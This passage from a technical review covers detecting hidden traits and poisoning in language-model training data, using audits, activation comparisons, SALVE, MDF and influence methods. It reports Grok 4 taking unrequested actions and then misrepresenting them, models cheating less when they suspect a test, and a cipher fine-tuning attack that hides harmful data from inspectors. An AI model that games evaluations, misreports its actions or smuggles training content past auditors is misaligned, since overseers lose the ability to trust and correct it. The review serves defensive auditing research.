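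Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seed instructions to 181. In its tests, two auditor models each used every instruction once on each model under test, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per model, giving 1,086 scores. Grok 4 often took actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. A list of single questions would probably have missed this pattern.

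Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the instructions could provoke the behaviour. The scores therefore suit a training-effect test, which needs only the difference between two copies. However, the 1,086 scores come from one trained model, and running more conversations is not a substitute for more training runs.

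### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often work out that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

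A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity that linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The essay objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

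A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 an opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment.

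Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially. A false description changed them in the opposite direction from a true one.

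A control removes some of this distortion, because both copies may have the same suspicions, but it does not restore the lost sensitivity. Suppose one copy would cheat in 34% of real tasks and the other in 50%, and suspicion cuts those rates to about 7% and 10%. By the earlier formula, the number of answers needed from each copy to detect the difference would rise from about 145 to about 1,350. If training had also taught the second copy to behave like the first whenever it suspected a test, no number of answers would be enough.

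Auditors can try to make tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor model for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47.3%. Some models also took less unprompted action, probably because the researchers had made the opportunities for misconduct less obvious and the models missed them. A lower score after such a change may therefore mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

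In later work, Anthropic gave the auditor system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. This raised a measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for cheating. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the auditor continue transcripts of real coding sessions.

### Comparing activations

An auditor with access to the weights can look for a change inside the model without staging a situation that might arouse suspicion. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and calculated the average difference:

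δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

They interpreted δ in two ways. One method converts δ into the words the model most closely associates with it. The other adds a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. After fine-tuning on false facts about baking, for instance, the model started putting recipes into unrelated answers.

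Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models whose training was known. A language model that received the method's results and could put five prompts to the models identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It was much worse at identifying details, earning one of the top two grades for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them.

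Cloud and colleagues had trained one of the 33 models on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The activation differences revealed the same preference in the trained model before the investigator had asked it anything. The test succeeded where inspecting the data would have given a reader nothing to find, although this is only one model and its training data was all of one kind.

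The traces were weaker when the data was more varied. Adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones reduced them considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the investigator usually could not identify even the general aim. The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The method is therefore most promising for small, specialised datasets.

Szablewski and colleagues found that detection also depends on how a model acquired its trait. They used seven training methods to give harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, to 61 versions of two small language models. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to identify the quirk from the activations. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

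The oracle's results led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for these models. The figure was 16.3% for students that had learned a quirk from one of these models' outputs, although the students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers. It was only 5.6% when the teacher had learned the quirk from preference data. The researchers suggest that quirks are easier to identify in the original models partly because their training text was written in an unnatural style, whereas students learn from their teachers' ordinary-sounding answers.

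In eight comparisons with the oracle, mixing in unrelated data clearly lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. This conflicts with the steady decline that Minder and colleagues found, so an auditor cannot predict from the mixture alone how well the method will work. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion weights, and larger ones might give different results. Still, a detection rate measured on models with deliberately planted traits may be far too high for a model trained on another model's answers.

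## Predicting the effect by running the model over the data

A training-effect test shows what a dataset does only after someone has trained a model on it. Several newer methods try to predict the effect before any fine-tuning by running the original model over the data. These methods measure the model's activations or the probability it gives each token, whereas people who use an LLM judge prompt it to assess what the text means.

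### Measuring a trait chosen in advance

Suppose an auditor worries that a dataset will make a model sycophantic. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to check, using a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait. An automated program finds this persona vector from a short description of the trait. *Persona Matters* (2026), which uses such vectors to change how models answer and mark short test questions, follows a similar procedure:

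1. Write system prompts that encourage the trait and others that encourage its opposite.
2. Ask the model the same 20 questions under both kinds of prompt, and keep the answers that a judge model rates as coherent and as showing the intended behaviour.
3. Average the model's activations over each set of answers, and subtract the second average from the first.

Anthropic added the vectors to a model's activations while the model generated text, and confirmed that they affect its behaviour. The sycophancy vector made the model flatter users, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted during pretraining still steer the same traits after later training, so an auditor may not need a new vector for every version of a model.

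An activation a points along a vector v by the amount a · v / ‖v‖, called its projection. *Neural Transparency* (2025) applies this to system prompts, to help people anticipate how a chatbot will behave. For training data, Anthropic uses the projection difference, which compares each answer in the dataset with the answer that the original model would have given:

projection difference = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v / ‖v‖

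Here x is the request, y is the answer in the dataset, y′ is the model's own answer, and a is the activation averaged over the answer. The projection for the model's own answers is subtracted because a model has little to learn from answers it would have given anyway. Suppose v is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the dataset's answers have an average activation of (2, 1), their projection onto v is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. If the model's own answers average (1, 0.5), their projection is 1. The projection difference is 1, so training on the data should push the model towards the trait.

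Anthropic tested this on two small open models with datasets built to cause evil behaviour, sycophancy or hallucination. One dataset was made up of wrong answers to maths problems, and training on it produced all three traits. The projection difference predicted well which datasets would cause which traits.

A harder test used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. The researchers fine-tuned models on the examples with the highest projection difference for a trait, those with the lowest, or a random selection. High-scoring examples produced more of the trait than random ones, and low-scoring examples usually produced less. The pattern held even after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some high-scoring examples did not look like a problem to people either. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored high for sycophancy,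 and answers to vague requests scored high for hallucination, perhaps because answering a vague request often means inventing the missing details.

This is good evidence that activations can reveal a risk that a judge of meaning misses, in ordinary data that nobody designed to deceive. However, comparing the extremes of a huge collection does not show how many harmful examples an auditor would miss at any given cut-off. The examples are also readable, so an inspector who learned about vague requests from this study could look for them in the next dataset.

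### Adding the data's average activation to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use the dataset itself to make a steering vector. Their method is called MDF, for Manipulating Data Features:

1. Run the original model over each training example and record its activations at the last token, in every layer.
2. Average these over the dataset, which gives one vector h per layer.
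3. Ask the original model some test questions, such as its favourite animal, while replacing each activation a with a + αh. The number α sets the strength.
4. Count how often the answers show the suspected trait, and use that rate as the forecast.

The researchers tried this on data from teachers with a hidden preference for pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. The panda data consisted of number sequences, and the rest were ordinary requests with short answers. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

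| Target | Original model | After fine-tuning | MDF's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the rise. For New York, MDF predicted a small increase, but the preference almost vanished. The hidden preference probably did not cause that fall, because fine-tuning on control data without the preference lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%. MDF found no notable shift for the control data either, so it missed a drop of 75 percentage points that an auditor would presumably want to know about.

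The forecasts also depend on α. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which they also describe as the result at the largest α that still produced coherent text. An auditor who does not yet know the outcome cannot tell which forecast is best. They could choose the largest α that produces coherent text, but then the size of the forecast would depend partly on how much the model can be disturbed before its text becomes incoherent. With an average taken from 32 of the Reagan examples, the forecast was 18.8% at α = 1 and 21.4% at α = 2, but fell to 3.2% at α = 3, when the model began to write nonsense. The researchers also counted small shifts as no shift, using a threshold that differed between models and tasks.

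A predicted rise in unsafe behaviour may also come partly from disturbing the model and not from anything in the data. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of a set of attack prompts. Fine-tuning it on harmless instructions that included discussion of safety raised this to 41.85%, while MDF predicted 47.25%. But subtracting the dataset's average at the same strength, instead of adding it, also raised the rate, to 48.00%. Adding a random vector, however, lowered it to 35.68%.

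Wang and colleagues compared MDF with a keyword search and with GPT-4o as a judge, and neither detected anything in any of the four biased datasets. The judge failed even though its instructions explained subliminal learning, named the preference for Reagan and listed signs to look for, such as a folksy storytelling style. Both methods failed partly because people and language models had already screened out anything that seemed related to the target when the datasets were built. Despite this screening, in a sample of 200 examples from each dataset, the activations favoured the words "New York City" more for the biased data than for the control data, and the gap grew towards the end of the examples.

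MDF took about 450 seconds on one processor for the panda data, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. Saving half an hour hardly justifies the loss of accuracy when an auditor could train the model instead, but the saving would matter with a much larger model or hundreds of datasets to compare. MDF may also do worse on realistic data, because the researchers tested it only on datasets in which every example came from a biased teacher. A single average per layer may lose important detail too, since Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitate their teachers more in individual activations than in broad meaning.

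### Searching for the instruction that explains the data

An auditor using MDF has to think to ask about pandas. SALVE, introduced in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, generates its own guess at the trait. It relies on the fact that the teacher's trait often comes from a system prompt, so an auditor who could recover the prompt from the teacher's answers would know the trait.

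Let s* be the teacher's prompt and s any candidate. The loss of the candidate, L(s), is the average of −log p(y | x, s) over requests x and the teacher's answers y, where p is the probability that the original model gives to an answer. Adding and subtracting log p(y | x, s*) splits this loss into two parts:

L(s) = H + average over x of KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

H is the entropy of the teacher's answers, the randomness that no candidate can predict, and is the same for every s. The second part is a KL divergence, which measures how far the candidate's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so the teacher's own prompt has the lowest expected loss. Hu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the model's weights, two different prompts never produce identical probabilities, so no other prompt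 has an expected loss as low.

This can work even on data that looks random. In an invented example, the teacher's prompt makes it write an odd number 60% of the time, while the model without the prompt does so 50% of the time. H is then 0.673, while a candidate that predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693 and one that predicts 70% has a loss of 0.696. The true prompt's loss is lower by only about 0.02 per number, which a person reading a few lines would never notice. Over 1,000 independent numbers, this difference adds up to about 20, which typically makes the data hundreds of millions of times more probable under the true prompt than under the 50% candidate.

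Real datasets are finite, and the usual sampling and filtering rules distort them slightly. Nobody can try every possible prompt either, so SALVE searches for one that comes close:

1. Put 128 adjustable lists of numbers where the system prompt would go. This "soft prompt" does not have to correspond to any words. Adjust it by gradient descent to lower the loss on the dataset, leaving the model's weights alone.
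2. With the soft prompt in place, ask the model to repeat its system prompt. It often responds with ordinary sentences that describe what the soft prompt makes it do.
3. Build up a description one sentence at a time. For each of the four best partial descriptions, generate 16 possible next sentences, then measure the loss of every extended description on 256 training examples and keep the best four.
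4. After up to 12 rounds, return the description with the lowest loss.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on number sequences from each of four teacher models, which favored cats, dogs, eagles and owls respectively. The table compares SALVE with other ways of searching for a prompt. The last column shows how often the original model named the right animal when given the recovered prompt.

| Prompt | Loss on the data | Prompts that named the animal | Model names the animal |
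|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's actual prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO, an earlier method that also uses soft prompts | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| Search over individual tokens, guided by gradients | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| Suggestions from GPT-5.4-mini | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| No prompt | 0.523 | – | 4% |

For the cat data, SALVE's best prompt described an assistant with a profound love for cats. The token search lowered the loss but produced gibberish. GPT-5.4-mini was given training examples and the scores of its earlier suggestions over 50 rounds, but its best suggestion for the same data was an instruction to act as a strict solver of number puzzles. It did much better when the hidden instruction was visible in the data, as when the teacher was prompted to use only the digits 6 and 7, which GPT-5.4-mini recovered in all five runs.

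When the researchers diluted the biased data with unrelated numbers, SALVE generally identified the animal as long as enough biased data remained to change a student's preference. SALVE can also find a trait that students fail to learn, so a positive result doesn't establish whether a particular training recipe would pass the trait on.

The method was much less reliable when a steering vector, instead of a system prompt, had given the teacher its trait. No original prompt exists in that case, so SALVE can only look for one with a similar effect. The recovered prompt named the animal in 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, SALVE tried a prompt that named the animal but chose one that fitted the data better. Some of the successes would also have been hard for an auditor to recognise. For example, one prompt recovered for a dog-loving teacher was an instruction to write a sentence containing the words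 dog, cat, owner, park and play.

### Traits in preference data

Hu and colleagues also ran SALVE on the preference pairs that a small model had selected to promote sycophancy or harmful behaviour. To score each recovered prompt, they had a language model read it and predict five ways training might have changed the student, then had a judge check whether any prediction matched the real trait. The predictions included the right trait 65% of the time for sycophancy and 75% for harmful behaviour, averaged over five student models. Prompts recovered from randomly selected pairs almost always scored zero.

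The average for sycophancy covers a wide range across models, from 30% for Qwen2.5-7B to 100% for OLMo-3-7B. The scoring can also be lenient. One control run returned an empty prompt and still scored 40% for sycophancy, presumably because the language model guessed a common fault.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for unwanted lessons in preference data by comparing the preferred answers with the rejected ones. They studied Dolci, the public preference data for OLMo 3, with a version of Llama-3.1-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features, then grouped related features into concepts, such as refusing a request or discussing religion. For each pair of answers and each concept, they calculated a score u, positive if the concept's features appear more in the preferred answer and negative if they appear more in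 the rejected one.

They then grouped pairs whose answers involved similar concepts, regardless of which answer was preferred, and calculated for each group

Δ = average u inside the group − average u outside it

The subtraction removes differences that appear across the whole dataset, which can arise simply because preferred answers tend to be longer. A large positive Δ suggests that training will strengthen the concept on that group's subjects. To guard against chance findings, the researchers kept only effects that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

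The researchers checked the forecasts by running the preference training. The predicted changes in the concepts closely matched the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A variant that groups examples by the type of request, and so can pick up rarer habits, was less accurate (R² = 0.58). Both figures come from the model's answers to Dolci's own prompts, so they do not show whether the method could predict a trait that spreads to unrelated subjects, as in emergent misalignment.

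The analysis found many examples in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, and standard tests confirmed that the training had weakened the model's refusals. The data also rewarded flattering replies to speculative physics questions, and links to resources on sensitive subjects. The links the trained model produced on these subjects were almost always invented. A patient reader could have found these examples, but the groups of requests often made up only about 0.1% of the data, so the method is a good way to decide what an inspector should read.

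The feature comparison may do less well with traits that aren't visible in the content of the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues traced a rise in sycophancy in OLMo 3 to the choice of models that wrote the answers in its preference data. Bhalla and colleagues found little clear sycophancy in Dolci outside the physics questions, and their model's general sycophancy hardly changed during preference training. The two groups used different models and tests, so it is unclear whether the feature comparison would have detected the effect in OLMo 3.

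### Naming the trait in advance

These methods differ in how much an auditor must already suspect.

| Method | Does the auditor have to name the trait first? | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Projection difference | Yes, to extract the persona vector | A score for each example or for the whole dataset |
| MDF | Yes, to choose the test questions | A predicted rate of the behaviour |
| SALVE | No | A written prompt, which someone has to interpret |
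| Feature comparison | No | A ranked list of concepts, from which someone has to pick out the worrying ones |

Persona vectors are extracted automatically, so an auditor could compute the projection difference for a long list of traits. The list would probably have included sycophancy, but it is unlikely that anyone would have added a 19th-century persona before researchers discovered that old bird names could produce one. SALVE and the feature comparison are better suited to finding such unexpected effects, although neither study tested its method on the bird-name dataset. SALVE is also limited because one short prompt can describe only a dataset's most prominent effects, and the recovered text sometimes contains invented details.

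### Who can find a hidden trait

SALVE recovered the word "owl" from an owl-loving teacher's numbers in all five runs, although a human reader could not have told those numbers from an ordinary teacher's. This counts against the claim that no reader of any kind could find the trait in the data.

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the data hides the trait from readers who judge the data by its meaning. GPT-4o missed the preference for Reagan even when its instructions named it, and GPT-5.4-mini could find a hidden instruction only when the numbers visibly followed it. Qwen2.5-7B, though much less capable than GPT-5.4-mini, revealed the owls because the researchers measured how well different prompts predicted the data instead of asking what the numbers meant. If Blank and colleagues are right about how the trait transfers, such measurements can work because the numbers carry a trace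 of the teacher's steering vector.

These results fit well with the comparison to encryption from the theory of usable information, and Hu and colleagues also tried SALVE on data written in an actual cipher. In this attack, someone fine-tunes a model first on harmless examples that teach it the cipher, then on harmful requests and answers written in it. An inspector without the key sees nothing objectionable in the second dataset. But the model has learned the key, and SALVE used it to recover prompts that described the harmful instructions in plain language, often explicitly.

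An auditor therefore needs the right model as well as the right method. The identifiability argument assumes that the auditor has the same model that generated the data, and Hu and colleagues used the teacher's own model for all their number sequences. Someone who doesn't know which model generated a dataset might have to try many, and might not have access to the right one's weights. Outside auditors have a similar problem when the developer's model is private, because all four methods require access to its internal workings. It is also unclear how often SALVE would miss a trait, or report one that isn't there, in the data that developers ordinarily use.

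## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

When a trained model misbehaves, an investigator may want to know which training examples are responsible. Data attribution methods score every training example for its contribution to a chosen behaviour.

Ideally, the investigator would remove one example, retrain the model from scratch and measure how much the behaviour changed. This leave-one-out test does not rely on the example's meaning, so it could in principle work on number sequences as well as prose. But testing every example in a dataset of 6,000 would require 6,000 extra training runs, and the effect of one example is usually small compared with random variation between runs.

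Even a perfect leave-one-out test could mislead an investigator if the dataset contains near copies of an example. Garima and colleagues point out that removing one copy may change nothing, even though the copies together have a large effect. Each of an attacker's 250 similar documents could therefore score close to zero.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Suppose training has found the weights w that minimise the average loss over n examples, and someone then gives example z slightly more emphasis, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

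(1/n) Σ L(w, z_i) + ε L(w, z)

The gradient of this quantity must be zero at the new minimum. Working out how the minimum moves as ε rises from zero gives the effect on any measurement m of the model's behaviour:

dm/dε = −∇m(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(w, z)

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set out the full derivation. Each factor has its own job:

- ∇L(w, z) is the gradient of the loss on z. The minus sign is there because extra emphasis on z moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss.
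- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse converts the push from z into a movement. If the curvature is 4 for one weight and 0.25 for another, the same push of 1 moves the first weight by 0.25 and the second by 4, because the rest of the data holds the first weight more firmly in place.
- ∇m(w) converts the movement of the weights into a change in the measured behaviour.

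Removing z corresponds to setting ε to −1/n. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w for every input. If its loss is ½(w − y)² and its training targets are 1, 2, 3 and 6, training gives w = 3, the average. H is 1, and the gradient for the target 6 is −3, so dm/dε is 3 when m is the prediction. The formula predicts that removing the example with target 6 will lower the prediction by 3/4. Retraining actually lowers it by 1, from 3 to 2. With 1,000 examples, the formula would be off by 0.1%.

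The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 7 billion weights would need a table of about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. EK-FAC, a widely used approximation, replaces this table with products of much smaller tables for each layer. The formula's derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that neural networks usually violate both assumptions, and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates.

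### Gradient tracing and projected gradients

TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues introduced, needs no Hessian. It adds up an example's first-order effects over every training step that used it. Replaying a whole training run is impractical, so the usable version relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

score(z, z′) = Σ_i η_i ∇L(w_i, z) · ∇L(w_i, z′)

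Here w_i are the weights at checkpoint i, η_i is the learning rate, and z′ is the test example whose loss the investigator wants to explain. A positive score means that training on z helped with z′.

The method requires computing one gradient per example per checkpoint, which Garima and colleagues made faster for larger networks by using only the last layer. The choice of checkpoints affects the result. When they searched for mislabelled photographs, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, says that the ideal version assumes training on one example at a time, which would be far too slow in practice.

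Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, combine gradients with a small amount of retraining:

1. Train several copies of the model on random subsets of the data.
2. For each copy, calculate how its output on every training example responds to the weights.
3. Multiply each of these gradients by a random matrix, which shortens it greatly while roughly preserving dot products.
4. Score the examples with a formula that statisticians use to estimate leave-one-out effects in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier.
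5. Average over the copies and set small scores to zero.

For a single copy, the score of training example z for test example z′ is

φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) (1 − p)

where φ is a shortened gradient, Φ stacks those of all the training examples, and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of z. The middle factor does the work of the inverse Hessian but is small enough to compute.

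Park and colleagues judged methods by whether their scores could predict the output of models trained on random halves of a dataset. The most accurate earlier approach fits its scores to the results of retraining, which can require training tens of thousands of models. TRAK was about as accurate with less than a hundredth of the computation on average, while influence functions and TracIn were much less accurate. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that TRAK may fail to separate influential examples from irrelevant ones if the gradients are shortened too far.

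### Tests on emergent misalignment

Researchers can check attribution scores by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining and measuring the behaviour again. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* applies this check to emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then scored each example by its influence on the model's misaligned answers to general questions. They compared the scores with ratings from WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. Each result comes from 12 training runs.

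| Which 20% of the examples they removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

They also had an LLM judge rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and user vulnerability. Wrongness and overconfidence were moderately correlated with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. One of the ten most influential examples advises a job-seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. The first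 is more outlandish, but the researchers found no property visible to a reader that accounted for the influence scores.

In another test, half the advice was good. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998, while EK-FAC scored 0.9171 (guessing would score 0.5). But removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those WildGuard ranked highest. The examples that look most harmful are therefore not always the ones that change the model most.

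These results are good evidence that the scores carry information that a content filter misses. They only weakly support filtering as a fix for misalignment, because about 40% of answers were still misaligned after the researchers removed the most influential fifth of the data.

The ranking also depends on the model. Scores from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data by another model's scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own. Size mattered even within one family. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, scores from the 14-billion version had only half the effect of the 7-billion model's own scores. By contrast, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that data influences models consistently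 across scale. An auditor who has only a substitute model can expect some useful signal, but not a reliable list of the worst examples.

### Measuring influence on a concept

An ordinary influence function usually measures how a training example affects the loss on particular answers, so it can favour examples that merely share the answers' wording or subject. Concept Influence, a method from Kowal and colleagues, instead measures the effect on the model's activation along a persona vector. In one test, a model's violent advice about revenge also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The ordinary method linked the answer to examples about topics like legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence linked it to examples about conspiracy theories and criminality.

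In their main experiment, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong maths answers. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, retrained the model without the highest-ranked ones and had an LLM judge rate how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the rating on every dataset, and ranking with Concept Influence worked better than ranking with ordinary influence functions each time. Training only on the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the rating was near 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on a selected subset.

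Methods that need less compute did nearly as well in some cases. The table lists the time each took to score 1,000 examples, excluding Hessian preparation.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Projection of each answer onto the persona vector | 57 |

The fastest method sometimes failed completely on the maths dataset, where the harmful examples look nothing like evil answers. It did best on OpenAssistant, which contains conversations written by people. Fine-tuning a base model on the whole collection raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the method ranked safest gave an evil rating of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score. The extra computation needed for gradients is therefore easiest to justify when the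 training data and the unwanted behaviour have little in common.

### Hidden traits

Attribution would be most valuable for data such as number sequences from a teacher model with a hidden preference. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested it on three models, with three favourite animals each. They trained student models on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of the data and compared the results.

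EK-FAC worked well for a Qwen model and a preference for dogs. Training on only the top tenth of tokens produced as strong a preference as training on the full dataset. EK-FAC separated the data much less clearly for a preference for elephants on the same model. When the researchers scored whole sequences instead of tokens, EK-FAC's results were statistically indistinguishable from zero for three of the nine combinations. The researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences.

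Divergent tokens, the positions where different teachers would write different numbers, usually identified the signal better than attribution did. Finding them requires other versions of the teacher, which an auditor rarely has. Attribution needs no other teachers, but the researchers had to name the animal before they could calculate a score.

### Self-influence as a poison detector

An auditor with no particular behaviour to trace can calculate self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss. A mislabelled picture should score high, because few other examples help the model predict its wrong label. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the pictures by TracIn self-influence. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% when the pictures were ranked using influence functions.

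Deliberate poisons are harder to find this way. Zeng and colleagues, who also tested human annotators, used a version based on influence functions to pick the 100 pictures with the lowest self-influence in each class. The table shows how many of the 100 from the attacked class were clean.

| Attack | Random choice | Lowest self-influence |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 90% | 88.3% |
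| Feature collision | 90% | 91.7% |
| Conventional backdoor | 66.7% | 70.3% |

The method took about seven hours of computing, including training the model, and did worse than chance against two attacks and only slightly better than chance against the others. One likely reason is that an attacker's poisoned examples resemble each other, so each helps the model fit the rest and none stands out as an exception.

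### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training data consists of answers that the model writes during training. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for attribution in this setting. Nautiyal trained a small Qwen model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving extra reward to some early answers that contained "QZXBT". Nautiyal therefore knew which answers had taught the model this behaviour.

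Several standard methods were no better at finding the answers that had received the extra reward than ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, which makes no reference to the behaviour. Between 38% and 42% of the answers the methods picked had received the extra reward, compared with 39% to 42% for the gradient ranking and about 9% by chance. The algorithm learns only from differences in reward among answers to the same request. The extra reward created such differences, so steps that contained it tended to have large gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, but had not identified the answers that taught it the behaviour.

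Nautiyal then scored individual answers and corrected for how fluent they were. In this test, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training run | Gradient similarity to the behaviour | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Which measure performed better varied from run to run. When the second run's model gave a fresh set of answers, the score of 0.624 fell to 0.526, which was no longer clearly above chance. An auditor who tested only one run could have reached either conclusion. Gradients at the trigger word pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, so scoring individual words may be more promising. The study covers one small model, one algorithm and one planted word.

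### Are the estimates reliable for large networks?

Critics can point to the broken assumptions behind influence methods and to their poor record at tracing facts. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple word-matching search was better than an influence method at finding the documents that state a fact. Defenders can reply that an example may influence a model without stating anything relevant, so text matching is the wrong standard for judging these methods.

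In a fairer test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a certain property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 19% of the top sentences contained both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% contained just one.

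A low hit rate could therefore mean that the method failed or that the model learned from indirect evidence. The scores alone can't show which, because nobody knows the true effect of each example. Retraining is the best check, but it takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time to validate its attributions. Sindlinger and colleagues' models were also tiny by current standards, and each result came from a single run. The evidence supports treating influence scores as leads to investigate, at least for fine-tuning, but not as measurements of how much each example contributed.

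### Investigation and clearance

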